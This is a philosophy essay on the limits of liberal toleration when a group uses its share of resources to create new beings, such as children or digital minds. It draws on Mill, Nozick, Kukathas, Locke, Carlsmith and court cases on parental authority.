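# Creating new beings as the limit of moral toleration between value systems

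## Live and let live as a way to divide resources

Toleration, in political philosophy, means not interfering with something one judges wrong or bad, because one has stronger reasons to let it be. A common way to handle deep disagreement between groups is to give each a share of land, money or legal freedom and have the others leave it alone. European writers developed the idea of toleration largely in response to religious conflict, and their arguments mostly concern people who already exist and can speak, move away or sign a treaty. But a group can also use its share to create new beings, such as children, animals or, perhaps one day, minds that run on computers. Those beings did not choose the group's values or agree to the settlement that let the group make them. Some philosophers conclude that outsiders who should tolerate most of what a group does need not tolerate this. Others reply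 that a free society already lets people form communities, raise children and live by ideals their neighbours detest, and that making new beings falls under the same freedom.

A value system is a set of views about what is good and right, which a person or group uses to decide what to do with resources. An allotment is the share of resources that a settlement assigns to one value system. Under live and let live, each party decides how to use its own allotment and does not interfere with anyone else's.

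### Dividing instead of agreeing

The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 is an early case of live and let live. Catholic and Lutheran princes in the Holy Roman Empire could not agree on religion, so each prince chose the religion of his own territory. Their subjects had no say but could emigrate. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers a version on a far larger scale, in which people with very different values share out the resources of space.

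MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people with different value systems will ever agree. Almost everyone now thinks health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these things are useful for nearly any purpose, so the agreement is weak evidence about anyone's final aims. A hedonist, who thinks wellbeing consists of good experiences, and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both pay for hospitals. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the hedonist may favour something like undifferentiated bliss, in which few wants remain, and the two will have little left to agree on.

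Some present agreement also results from pressure. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, after the US federal government had pressed the church hard to give it up. Longer reflection might not produce agreement either. Two people who both reasoned their way to classical utilitarianism would still have to agree on which experiences are best, and on which kinds of brain or machine produce them with the fewest resources. This argument rests on a handful of cases, and nobody has data on what people would believe after a thousand years of thought, but the cases suggest that agreement is a poor thing to rely on.

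### One galaxy for some, the rest for others

Suppose most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who judge a population by adding up the wellbeing of everyone in it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a deal in which the majority takes the Milky Way and turns it into a good society of a familiar kind. The utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach and use them to produce as much wellbeing as they can.

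*No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), describes the sort of society the majority might want: a hundred billion happy people at any time, free to do almost anything that does not harm others, with war gone and the Earth's environment restored. It also estimates that human civilisation could still affect 20 billion galaxies. If the galaxies are equally useful, utilitarians who give one up can still achieve 99.999999995 per cent of what they could have achieved with all of them. The majority does nearly as well with only the Milky Way. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) reports an estimate of between a hundred billion and a trillion stars in the Milky Way, which is at least one for each inhabitant, so a second galaxy would add very little to what the majority cares about.

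The result depends on how each side values additional resources. If the majority gets a fraction *s* of the galaxies, the utilitarians get 1 − *s* of their maximum value. The majority gets close to its own maximum with a single galaxy. If the two sides swapped allotments, the utilitarians would drop to one 20-billionth of their maximum and the majority would gain little.

When two groups each value resources in proportion to how much they have, an even split gives each only half the value it would get from having everything. Both could do better if some use of the resources served both groups at once, but Forethought's essay gives reasons to think such uses are rare. In its example, Annie and Bob both prize worship but worship different deities. Although they closely resemble each other, each has more to gain from a deal with an environmentalist than from a deal with the other.

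Other writers have proposed similar divisions. Baum and Owe would preserve the Earth and a region around it for humans and other Earth-life, and rearrange the rest of the accessible cosmos to produce as much moral value as possible. They point out that Earth-life has so far sent only five probes towards interstellar space, so people who want to preserve life as it is would be giving up regions they have barely touched. They also describe a 2014 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to keep the Milky Way for humans and Earth-life and turn almost everything else into "hedonium", matter arranged to yield the most pleasurable experience. Baum and Owe consider the case for such a division strong but not definitive, because someone who believes that value should always be as great as possible has no principled reason to spare the Earth.

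The online essay *Stratified Utopia* describes a version with many layers, in which ordinary life goes on near the Earth and stranger aims govern regions further out. Its author expects that each side would get about 99 per cent of what it wants, but thinks this kind of outcome is only about 5 per cent likely and is somewhat uneasy about one side getting almost all the stars. Trade might produce divisions like these and threats might ruin them, but they are attractive because two parties who agree on almost nothing can both be nearly satisfied.

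The distant galaxies would probably contain mostly created beings, meaning moral patients who exist because someone chose to use resources to create them. A moral patient is a being, such as a child, whose interests count morally for its own sake. A digital mind is a possible moral patient that runs on computing hardware, though whether any program can have interests of its own remains an open question. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if digital beings come to exist in large numbers, they will probably far outnumber biological ones. One of the outer layers in *Stratified Utopia* might hold vast numbers of small minds in constant euphoria. For total utilitarians, creating such minds is close to the purpose of having the galaxies, since every additional good life adds to the sum, so they would fill their allotment with created beings.

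### What toleration requires

The majority in the Milky Way might find all this appalling and still leave it alone. Rainer Forst's *Toleration* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this attitude into three parts. The first is an objection. The tolerant person thinks the practice is wrong or bad, and without that judgement the attitude is indifference or approval. Elsewhere, Forst gives everyday examples, such as a friend's opinion or the smell of a particular food. The second is acceptance, for reasons that outweigh the objection without removing it. The third is a point of rejection, where the reasons against the practice become stronger than the reasons for putting up with it.

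A member of the majority might regard a galaxy of blissful minds, without friendship or knowledge, as a terrible waste. She might still accept it because peace matters more to her and she wants the utilitarians to stay out of the Milky Way. If she learned that the minds were in agony, she might well change her answer. The dispute over created beings is about when she should stop tolerating what others create, and whether creating a moral patient to live under values it had no part in choosing can be reason enough.

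Toleration also has to be voluntary. A group that leaves distant galaxies alone only because its ships cannot reach them is merely enduring what happens there. But on Forst's account, a group without the power to interfere can still be tolerant if it would hold back even with that power.

Forst distinguishes several conceptions of toleration, and two of them fit the galaxy example. On the coexistence conception, groups of roughly equal strength put up with one another to avoid a damaging conflict. His historical example is Augsburg, and he warns that such a truce may not last once one side grows stronger. On the respect conception, the parties regard one another as moral and political equals and look for common rules that all of them can accept. The choice between the two matters for created beings because a truce protects those who were strong enough to bargain for it, and a newly made mind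 has no bargaining power.

Forst holds that we cannot work out the limit of toleration from the concept itself. We need other reasons for setting it, and liberal thinkers have often drawn those reasons from two principles.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a person against that person's will only to prevent harm to others. Under this harm principle, neither the person's own good nor the neighbours' disgust is a sufficient reason. An old legal maxim often paired with the principle, *volenti non fit injuria*, holds that a person who consents is not wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example that everyone has a right not to be punched on the nose, but a boxer waives that right by agreeing to a match. Together, the principle and the maxim protect a community whose adult members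 all accepted its rules and who harm nobody outside it.

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the essayist Scott Alexander distinguishes a strict definition of harm, which covers little beyond violence and theft, from a loose one that includes indirect damage such as the effect of tobacco advertising. He thinks few people can accept the strict definition, and that the loose one revives the quarrels liberals hoped to end, since almost any way of life can be said to damage society somehow.

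Liberal neutrality is the view that nobody should justify political power by appeal to a contested view of the good life. A government may forbid assault for reasons that a Catholic, an atheist and a hedonist can all accept, but it may not forbid a form of worship on the ground that the true religion condemns it. Forst's respect conception comes close to neutrality because it calls for basic norms that favour no particular ethical or cultural community. For Alexander, the advantage of neutrality is that Catholics and Protestants can live side by side without first settling which of them is right. In the galaxy example, a neutral arbiter could not take away the utilitarians' allotment merely because most people find their idea of a good life empty. Neutral rules can still burden some people more than others. Forst's example is the exclusion of Islamic headscarves from French state schools,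 where a rule that keeps religion private most burdens people whose religion has a public side.

### Two societies made of communities

Both principles concern what outsiders may do. Two writers go further and describe a whole society made up of separate communities, each with its own way of life.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state, which protects life, liberty, property and contract and does little else. The book's last chapter sets out a "framework for utopia". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick, the framework keeps the peace among voluntarily formed communities and protects both their freedom to recruit members and each individual's freedom to enter and leave. A community's rules can be as strict as its members like, because people may give up rights when they join. Socialists can hold everything in common, provided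 they do not force anyone to join.

Nozick's argument for this rests largely on our ignorance of what the best society would be. He finds it incredible that one kind of society would be best for everyone, and he compares people who try to design it to cavemen planning the best possible society for all time. He thinks it is better to let people try out communities and abandon the ones that fail them. His framework has room for utopians who want a particular life for themselves and for those who hope to persuade everybody else. It does not allow utopians he calls imperialistic to force everyone into a single pattern.

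Much then depends on what makes membership voluntary, and the standard Nozick gives earlier in the book is easy to meet. A choice is involuntary only if other people limited the person's options by doing something they had no right to do. Limits set by nature don't count. He imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry and who all rank the opposite sex in the same order. The two at the top marry, then the next two, until the last pair can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick says the last pair still marry voluntarily, because everyone above them acted within their rights. He reasons the same way about a worker whose only alternative is to starve, and he expects some readers to object. A person can therefore belong to a community voluntarily, by this standard, even with almost nowhere else to go.

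Alexander's version begins with a wizard who reveals an unknown archipelago and offers a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Religious conservatives settle one island, radical egalitarians settle another, and a few people found a colony where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the staff room. Most communities have a charter and admit only people who accept it. A common government, UniGov, forbids war between the islands and stops them from harming one another in other ways, such as through carbon emissions. It also lets each island decide how much outside information to admit. Above all, it guarantees that anyone can leave, by offering free tickets out at its embassies and using its army against any community that tries to stop them. Alexander notes the resemblance to Nozick, but he regards the archipelago as a liberal and even left-wing utopia because people oppressed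 by their community can leave.

That guarantee goes beyond permission to leave. Someone with no money and no knowledge of the other islands may be unable to leave even if they are allowed to, so UniGov pays the fare, keeps its capital open to everyone and teaches children about the alternatives. An exit right here means a member's effective freedom to leave a group and live elsewhere.

Both designs rely on voluntary membership and freedom to leave. An outsider who dislikes what happens on an island can reason that the people there chose it and can go if they change their minds. This reasoning does not easily apply to a being that the community made, which did not choose to join and may be unable to leave if it runs on the community's own machines or could not live anywhere else. In the galaxy example, nearly everyone in the utilitarians' allotment would be such a being. A few thousand founders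 might agree to the division and then create more minds than there have ever been human beings. It is unclear what live and let live requires of the neighbours when a community has made most of its own members.

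## Why creating beings is said to end the case for toleration

Critics of live and let live can turn the doubt about communities that make their own members into an argument with five steps.

1. A group's use of its allotment is its own business because everyone the use affects agreed to it, can leave, or is not affected in a way that counts.
2. A created being did not agree to the use that brought it into existence, and could not have agreed.
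3. A created being often cannot leave.
4. Its interests count as much as anyone else's.
5. So the usual reasons for toleration do not cover what the group does to it.

The last step is modest because there may be unusual reasons for toleration. Two armed blocs might ignore each other's creations to avoid a war, as in Forst's coexistence conception, even though neither thinks those creations are the other's private business.

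### The neighbours who like paperclips

Mill's *On Liberty* is a source for Premise 1. Mill wanted people to have perfect legal and social freedom wherever their conduct affects nobody else, or need not affect others "unless they like". Everyone concerned must be of full age and have ordinary understanding. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (January 2024), defends a similar freedom and says where he thinks it stops.

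Clippy is the nickname of an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips and would take everyone apart for raw material. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about such an AI often fail to separate two fears. One is that it will kill people, steal their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that it will control most of the future and use it for something worthless. Killing and theft are plainly wrong under ordinary liberal morality, but it is much less clear why it would be wrong for people to use their own resources for worthless things.

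To separate these fears, Carlsmith imagines a society like ours with one extra group, a sect of humans, begun in the 1960s, who like paperclips. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulous about the law, and they mainly want to spend their money making paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their backyards, and the richer members own warehouses. Carlsmith doubts that the neighbours have any grievance. Other people on the street collect stamps, play noise music or sit drunk in front of bad television. A liberal asks whether the sect's members are breaking the law or directly hurting anyone, adds some further conditions that people dispute, and otherwise leaves them alone.

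Carlsmith pictures the world as divided into regions, each of which properly belongs to some person or group. Property is the standard example, and a person's body is another. Some preferences are about respecting the borders between regions, so that nobody steals and exchanges are voluntary. He calls a preference "meddling" if it is about what somebody else does inside a region that is properly theirs. A wish that the paperclip-makers did something better with their money would count. Many theories of what makes a world good are meddling in this sense, because they rank whole worlds, including what happens inside other people's regions. A total utilitarian, for example, has to wish that the matter in people's stamp albums were hedonium instead, a substance optimized for pleasure.

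Carlsmith still favours toleration when the stakes are enormous. Suppose the paperclip-makers are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, enrich their neighbours, and honestly acquire most of the future's resources, while everyone else keeps a large, secure backyard. Carlsmith thinks turning nearly all the reachable galaxies into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. But he sees the dispute as a contest over who gets the bigger backyard, more like two countries racing to settle empty land than one country repelling an invader. He does not think it justifies the kind of force that an invasion would.

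Carlsmith's case for toleration stops where someone else lives inside the region a person controls. People argue about how much of a child's life a parent should control, but nobody may torture a child, even in the privacy of their own living room. Countries should respect one another's borders, but some human rights abuses justify crossing them. Carlsmith expects the same question to arise once people can make digital minds suffer on a personal computer, and he answers that owning a backyard no more permits someone to abuse digital minds there than to abuse their children there.

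He also explains why this limit belongs to the same ethic as the freedom it restricts. When outsiders are right to cross a boundary, he says, it is often because someone has violated another boundary inside it. A child has a region of its own, beginning with its body, so an outsider who wants the torture to stop is asking people to respect a border rather than expressing a meddling preference. If this is right, a created being that matters morally has its own region as soon as it exists, and owning the surrounding land does not give anyone ownership of that region.

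The explanation works well for torture but less well for less extreme cases. Parents also override a child's wishes about its own time and body when they decide what it eats, send it to school and have it vaccinated. Boundaries alone do not explain why this is acceptable and abuse is not, so we seem to need a judgement about harm as well. Carlsmith concedes that any serious ethics of boundaries faces hard questions, including when something comes to belong to someone, and he does not claim to have settled them.

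### Nobody agrees to be made

Premise 2 is close to a logical truth. Nobody can ask a being whether it wants to be created until it exists, and by then its makers have already decided. They therefore cannot defend at least the act of creating it by appealing to the old maxim that a person who consents is not wronged.

Because no one can agree to be created, someone who makes a mind that suffers cannot defend the act by appealing to consent, as a boxer can when he hurts an opponent who agreed to the match. They must defend it on other grounds, perhaps by arguing that the mind's life is good on the whole. The lack of consent does not show that creating someone is always wrong, since no human being agreed to be born and few people think that every parent has wronged their child.

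There may be substitutes for agreement. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a scenario in which a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can use to run simulations of themselves or to make something that everyone values. A simulated copy might remember deciding to run the simulations, and might sincerely say that it had agreed. This is the best candidate for an exception to premise 2, but it is doubtful. The person who made the decision expected to go on owning the galaxy, so they hardly agreed to be one of the many beings inside it, which is the copy's position.

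Another substitute is to create only beings that would agree to being created. In the discussion of *The Elysium Proposal*, a plan for giving people separate utopias, a critic considers a rule that every created mind must enthusiastically consent to its own creation and that nobody may torture it. The critic argues that a clever party could obey this rule and still build a mind that suffers in ways other people would find horrific, possibly to hurt someone who cares about such minds. When the maker chooses a mind's opinions along with everything else about it, the mind's consent is little evidence of how its life will go.

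The word "often" is needed in Premise 3 because being unable to leave is not always permanent. A child who cannot leave home at five can usually leave at twenty. A digital mind may be tied to the group's own machines, but people could change that arrangement. A body like Alexander's UniGov could move a mind that asks to leave onto neutral hardware and pay for the electricity.

An exit right of this kind would weaken the argument in the case of beings that can understand the offer. It would not help an animal, or a simple mind in constant distress that cannot conceive of leaving. It also would not undo what a being had suffered before the offer, which for a digital mind might be a great deal, if programs can suffer at all. *Digital minds must be protected from torture*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that people could design digital minds to feel far worse suffering than any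 biological organism can, and could probably control how long it lasted.

### Whose interests count

Two examples in Bostrom (2018), *The Interests of Digital Minds*, show what premise 4 adds. If a visitor kicks over a little pyramid of pebbles you have stacked, he may have wronged you, but he has not wronged the pyramid. If he kicks your dog with your permission, he has not wronged you, but he has still done something wrong because he has hurt the dog. *What is sentience?* makes the same point about a car. Any duty not to destroy the car rests on the interests of someone else, such as the owner, who could give permission. A dog's owner cannot waive the dog's claim, and a group that owns an allotment likewise cannot waive the claims of any moral patient it makes there.

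The dog example also shows that premise 4 is stronger than it needs to be. Most people do not think a dog counts as much as a human being, yet they do not think its owner's permission is enough to justify how it is treated. For the argument to work, a created being only has to count for something in its own right. How much it counts will affect how much freedom the group should give up for its sake.

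A harder problem is that nobody knows which digital systems, if any, have interests. Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators who have nailed a building shut and are about to release the gas. One hears something like a knock from inside. The other asks whether it was only the wind and, when the first can't be certain, tells him to start fumigating. Bostrom concludes that people who are unsure should at least take easy and inexpensive precautions. Carlsmith suspects that our present concept of consciousness may not justify the moral importance people give it, and he is inclined to tolerate and respect sophisticated agents even if they are not conscious. But he is more comfortable focusing on consciousness, or whatever related property turns out to matter, when deciding what to build within one's own domain.

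So two groups might accept all five steps and still disagree about a particular building full of computers. A group that thinks programs feel nothing will see the building as another paperclip warehouse, while the other group may think it is full of victims.

Outsiders who care about created beings may be able to buy protection for them, but according to premise 4 the beings have a claim that does not depend on these outsiders. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* offers some hope of such deals. If the majority would give up little by improving the lives of digital beings, a minority that cares about them could bargain for it. The essay also describes Alice, who does not care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over some of his resources. In both kinds of deal, the beings' welfare matters only as something that a bargainer wants.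 If nobody like Bob exists, or if he runs out of money, they get nothing.

### Five uses of one allotment

A third-party complaint is an objection on behalf of a being who is affected by an arrangement but did not agree to it. People can easily mistake their own distaste for such a complaint, or disguise it as one. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that every outsider who objects to how a group uses its allotment has vanished, and ask whether anyone who remains has a complaint about that use.

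| Use of the allotment | Who remains | What the objection rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | The makers, who chose this | Distaste |
| A monument that outsiders find blasphemous | The builders, who chose this | Distaste |
| Consenting adults who live in pain | The adults, who agreed and can leave | Distaste, or a concern that the adults may reject |
| New minds made to suffer | The minds, who agreed to nothing | A third-party complaint |
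| New minds with good lives | The minds, who have little to complain of | Mostly distaste |

The paperclips are the easy case, since the only loss is that someone else would have used the metal better. The monument is harder because outsiders did not agree to it and may find it deeply distressing, which makes them third parties in a loose sense. But it affects them only through their own judgement of it. If that were enough, any value system could veto any use of any allotment by objecting strongly enough. A believer may answer that the injured party is God, who would still exist if the outsiders vanished. There is no neutral reply to this, because the test counts only beings whose interests people of different faiths can recognise, and the believer has not agreed to that restriction.

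Sorrow for a community of adults in pain may be kinder than disgust, but Mill would not let an outsider act on it by force. In *On Liberty*, a bystander may pull back a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. When the danger is only a risk, he alone can judge whether it is worth running, and others may do no more than warn him. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or otherwise unable to think clearly. By this standard, no one may force the adults to stop as long as they understand what they have chosen and can still leave. But if they raise a child in the same pain, their own agreement does not answer the child's complaint.

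If new minds suffered exactly as much as those adults, someone who judges an allotment only by adding up pleasure and pain would consider the two cases equally bad. Yet only the new minds give rise to a third-party complaint, solely because the adults agreed to their situation and are free to leave. The test therefore does not measure how bad a situation is. An outsider might reasonably think that a galaxy of paperclips is a greater loss than one suffering mind, but only the mind would give her a third-party complaint.

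The minds with good lives are the most difficult case. Nobody asked them either, and they may be just as unable to leave, but it is hard to say what they would complain about. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, discusses "super-beneficiaries", beings that could get much more wellbeing out of resources than a human can. According to a summary, the paper finds some moral reason to create them, because some reasonable moral views hold that doing so is good in itself and others hold that it is neutral. An outsider who finds these happy lives shallow is in much the same position as the neighbours of the paperclip-makers.

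Creating minds with good lives can still lead to complaints later. The group might stop paying for the machines or start treating the minds badly. The minds might also have claims on outsiders. Shulman and Bostrom think that super-beneficiaries with at least the moral status of human beings could have extreme moral claims. If interests count equally wherever they are, as they do under premise 4, those claims do not obviously stop at the border between two allotments. The majority in the Milky Way might then owe resources to minds it never wanted anyone to make, which would give it a complaint based on more than distaste.

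### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The five steps might support a weak conclusion, that some creations may not be tolerated, or a strong one, that no creation is a private matter.

The weak conclusion depends on premise 2, that the being did not agree, and on a weaker form of premise 4, that its interests count for something. It also requires that, in the particular case, the being's life is bad or the group treats it badly. It does not depend on premise 3, because a being that someone tortures for an hour and then releases still has a complaint about that hour. Philosophers dispute whether creating a being can itself harm it, but mistreating a being that already exists harms it in the ordinary sense.

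Carlsmith holds the weak conclusion. He would tolerate peaceful beings who make paperclips in their backyards, but not sadists who use their backyards as torture chambers or people who insist on owning sentient slaves that suffer. He notes that when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a story in which humans are moved to intervene against aliens, "Three Worlds Collide", he made the aliens eat their own conscious children; merely wasting resources would not have been enough.

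Carlsmith admits that a liberal who draws this line is not a fully "neutral arbiter". He says that drawing it means taking a stand, and probably relying on values that are specifically human, or at least not universal. He does not claim to know the best version of that stand. A group that prizes suffering will see the rule as other people's values backed by force. But a sadist can say the same about the law against torturing children, and few people think less of that law as a result. The lack of neutrality is more awkward when people disagree about which beings can suffer, since both sides may be decent.

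Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies the weak conclusion to space. It describes a "galactic anarchy" in which everyone founds whatever society they like, with no central authority. Among other dangers, a misguided or malevolent civilisation could create suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming, and the rest of the universe could do nothing about it. The chance may be tiny in any one star system, but the essay treats some such disaster as statistically inevitable across billions of galaxies, each drifting away from its parent culture. This assumes the risks are largely independent. If all the settlers carried a reliable safeguard from the start, the number of star systems would matter much less.

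Reasoning about risk in this way also pushes people towards the strong conclusion. If nobody can tell in advance which allotments will go wrong, outsiders have a reason to take an interest in all of them. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* comes close to this position. It objects that anyone is now allowed to create artificial sentient beings, own them and treat them as they please. It calls for governments to regulate their creation on behalf of society, and suggests that it may be best never to create them at all. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* also argues that there is a strong ethical case for waiting until people know how to treat digital minds decently, but denies that prevention requires prohibition.

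Animal research shows how a practice can be a public matter without being banned. In the United Kingdom, as Bostrom describes the rules, every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence, and every application must assess the project's costs and benefits. Officials can approve many experiments under such a system, but a laboratory can't decide on its own to run one. On this model, the strong conclusion would give outsiders a right to ask questions and set conditions before a group makes any new mind.

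Even so, the strong conclusion needs much more than the weak one. Premise 1 has to become an "only if" claim, under which a use is private only through agreement, exit or the absence of any effect that counts. Premise 3 has to hold for every created being, because otherwise a generous exit right would make some creations private again. Someone also has to show that coming into existence affects a being in a way that counts, even when its life is good. A defender who argues from risk can do without all three, but must then show that the danger is serious enough to justify scrutinising the harmless cases too.

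Children are an obvious difficulty for both versions. A baby has not agreed to anything and cannot leave, its interests count fully, and some parents turn out to be cruel. Most people accept that the state may take a child away from abusive parents, but would be appalled if it required a licence to have children. The weak conclusion fits both reactions. Someone who holds the strong conclusion must either accept licences for parents or explain why digital minds are different, perhaps because one owner could make millions of them and choose what they are like.

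Ending toleration here would also weaken the peace that live and let live was meant to secure. Carlsmith warns that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for coercion, the more they invite either violence or uniformity. Forethought adds that under majority rule, a majority could ban things that a minority values highly but the majority does not. The total utilitarians agreed to give up the Milky Way so that they could fill the other galaxies with happy minds. If no creation is a private matter, almost everything they planned to do there would need their neighbours' permission.

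## The reply from freedom of association and parental authority

Every community that outlives its founders has members who never chose it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had to rely on converts and adopted orphans, and they shrank from several thousand people in the nineteenth century to a handful today. Other groups have children and raise them in their own language, religion and idea of a good life. Liberal societies tolerate this, whether the parents are Catholics or atheists.

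Defenders of live and let live can therefore say that the five-step argument proves too much. If a group loses its claim to be left alone as soon as it creates someone who did not consent, then no religion, nation or family has that claim. Tolerating a group on condition that it has no children would mean tolerating it only until its present members die. The liberal majority also raises children in its own values. On this view, the utilitarians who fill distant galaxies with new minds are doing what the majority does in the Milky Way, and they deserve the same freedom to choose their company and bring up the next generation.

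Most people who find this persuasive would still make an exception for cruelty. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas makes far fewer exceptions than most.

### Kukathas's islands

Kukathas's *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) describes a liberal society as a sea of small islands. Each island is an association that sets its own rules and can enforce them on its members. Norton's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003) explains that the society is liberal because people can form islands and move between them, even if life on a given island is not liberal at all. Most liberals think a society must protect the freedoms to associate and to leave in order to be liberal, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking that protecting them is enough.

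Kukathas begins from conscience. People suffer when they act against their conscience, and some would rather die than do so. In his view, a society respects conscience when it does not force people to live in ways their conscience cannot accept. They need not have chosen their way of life or even thought about it. He describes a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his district but has family, friends, a skill he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. He suggests that this man may have a greater interest in avoiding challenges to his beliefs than in facing them.

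This approach also leaves children in whatever group they are born into, and Kukathas admits that the result is troubling. In a passage quoted in *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021), he accepts that female genital mutilation, ritual scarring and the physical oppression of women could continue in his liberal order, which would leave children "at the mercy of their groups". He adds that his position does not entitle parents to kill their children. In an earlier lecture on toleration, in Papers on Parliament (1999), he remarked that almost everyone favours tolerance but hastens to add that this does not mean anything goes.

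Kukathas accepts so much partly for the sake of peace, since attempts to force different groups into one culture have often ended in violence. He also distrusts power, and argues in *Theoretical Foundations of Multiculturalism* that when people disagree about what is good and right, nobody should use power to enforce the dominant view. The people who run an authority strong enough to correct every family will judge families by their own standards. If those standards are bad, they can harm people in every community at once, whereas a bad community harms its own members. He mentions Australia, which for much of the twentieth century tried to assimilate Aboriginal people into a mainly European society. Australian officials took thousands of Aboriginal children from their families, often believing that they were rescuing them, and in 2008 the prime minister apologised.

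Norton agrees that states have a poor record here, but he says this is a reason for caution and does not show that intervention is never justified. This seems right, because states have also saved many children from violent homes, and a rule against intervening would have victims too, whom outsiders might never hear about because nobody had looked.

Kukathas's distrust of power also counts against leaving the makers of digital minds alone. Whoever runs the machines that a digital mind depends on may be able to copy, alter or stop it, which is more power than any government has had over its subjects. If the danger is concentrated power, it clearly arises when one owner has a million such minds. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that people could create, imprison, mistreat or murder digital minds inside a computer without anyone outside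 noticing.

Kukathas rules out slavery and physical coercion. He describes slavery as a system that forces people to belong to a society while forbidding them to integrate into it, and an owner who refuses to release a mind from his machines seems to do something similar. So even Kukathas's very permissive version of the reply may not protect such an owner.

It is also unclear how the owner and his minds have associated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* distinguishes the rights to exclude and to exit from the right to organizational autonomy, which lets an association run its own affairs. A monastery plausibly has that autonomy because the monks joined it. If someone makes a million minds by himself, none of them joined, so he needs another reason why outsiders should not interfere. He might say that the minds are his because he made them.

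### Whether makers own what they make

Sir Robert Filmer's *Patriarcha*, published posthumously in 1680, defended absolute monarchy by deriving the power of kings from Adam's power as a father. John Locke replied in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), where he also answered an argument he had heard from others, that fathers have absolute power over their children because they give them life. Locke held that God makes people, so they belong to God. He argued that a father is not a maker in the relevant sense, because he does not know how to put together a living body and is seldom thinking beyond his own appetite when he begets a child. Locke added that even if begetting a child gave someone a title to it, the mother would have at least an equal share, since she nourishes the child from her own body.

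In Locke's account, parents have power over their children because they have a duty to look after them until the children can reason for themselves. The power ends when the children reach that point. A father who abandons his child loses this power, and a foster father who brings the child up acquires it.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick raises a difficulty for Locke. Locke believed that people come to own things by working on them, so he needs some reason why parents do not own the children they produce. He could say that parents do not make their children, because making something requires understanding and controlling the whole process. But by that standard, people do not make many of the things Locke wants them to own. A farmer could not explain how to build an ear of wheat, yet on Locke's view he owns his harvest. Nor can Locke easily say that no maker can own a person, since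 he believes that God owns us because he made us.

Susan Moller Okin used this problem to argue against Nozick in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). Nozick holds that someone who makes a thing with her own labour, from materials she acquired fairly, is entitled to it. A pregnant woman makes a baby with her own body, from food she bought and sperm that a man gave or sold to her, so by Nozick's rule she owns the baby. Since everyone has a mother, everyone starts life as someone else's property, which contradicts the self-ownership that Nozick's theory starts from. Okin wanted to show that the rule leads to absurdity when applied consistently, not to propose that mothers should own their children.

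Nozick's defenders can add that nobody may own a person, even one they made. The amendment is sensible, but it removes the claim that the owner of a million minds relied on.

Locke's own answer would help less with digital minds than with children. A programmer might one day understand the mind she is making far better than any father understands a child, and she might plan every part of it. If knowingly making something gave her ownership of it, she would have a stronger claim to it than any parent has to a child. Locke's account of parental duty avoids this problem because it gives authority to whoever looks after the child, for the child's benefit. Someone who makes minds to use them could not claim authority on that basis.

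### Parents, courts and the child's future

In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill discusses the Mormons, who were then practising plural marriage in Utah. He says nobody disapproves of the practice more deeply than he does, and he thinks it reinforces the subjection of women. But he considers it as voluntary for the women involved as any other form of marriage, and the Mormons had moved to a remote place where they troubled nobody else. One writer had proposed a "civilizade", a crusade to civilize them, but Mill would send missionaries instead. He would let the Mormons live under their own laws as long as they did not attack other nations and gave dissatisfied members complete freedom to leave.

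Mill does not say in that passage what the Mormons owe the children born among them, but he discusses parents' duties in the next chapter. He complains that people object to any legal interference with a father's control, as if his children were literally a part of him. He wants the state to require an education for every child, check the results by public examination and fine fathers whose children fail without a good excuse, though it need not run the schools. He also holds that people are responsible for the act of causing someone to exist. Adults in Utah may therefore live as they like, but they may not keep their children ignorant. Education also makes the freedom to leave more useful, since a girl who can read is more likely to learn that she could live somewhere else.

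Courts in the United States have had to decide how far a religious community's freedom extends over its children. Jeffrey Shulman's *Who Owns the Soul of the Child?* (2012) describes how nine-year-old Betty Simmons went with her aunt and guardian, Sarah Prince, to distribute religious literature on the streets of Brockton, Massachusetts. They were Jehovah's Witnesses, and Betty believed God required her to do it. Prince did not usually let her preach in the street at night, but gave in that evening when Betty cried. State law forbade girls under eighteen to sell magazines in the street, and the state prosecuted Prince for letting Betty do it.

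In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld her conviction, holding that the state, as a guardian of children's welfare, may restrict what parents do even when they act from religious belief. The court said that parents may become martyrs themselves but are not free to make martyrs of children who are too young to choose. The principle is easier to accept than its application to this case, because Betty wanted to be there and her aunt was standing nearby.

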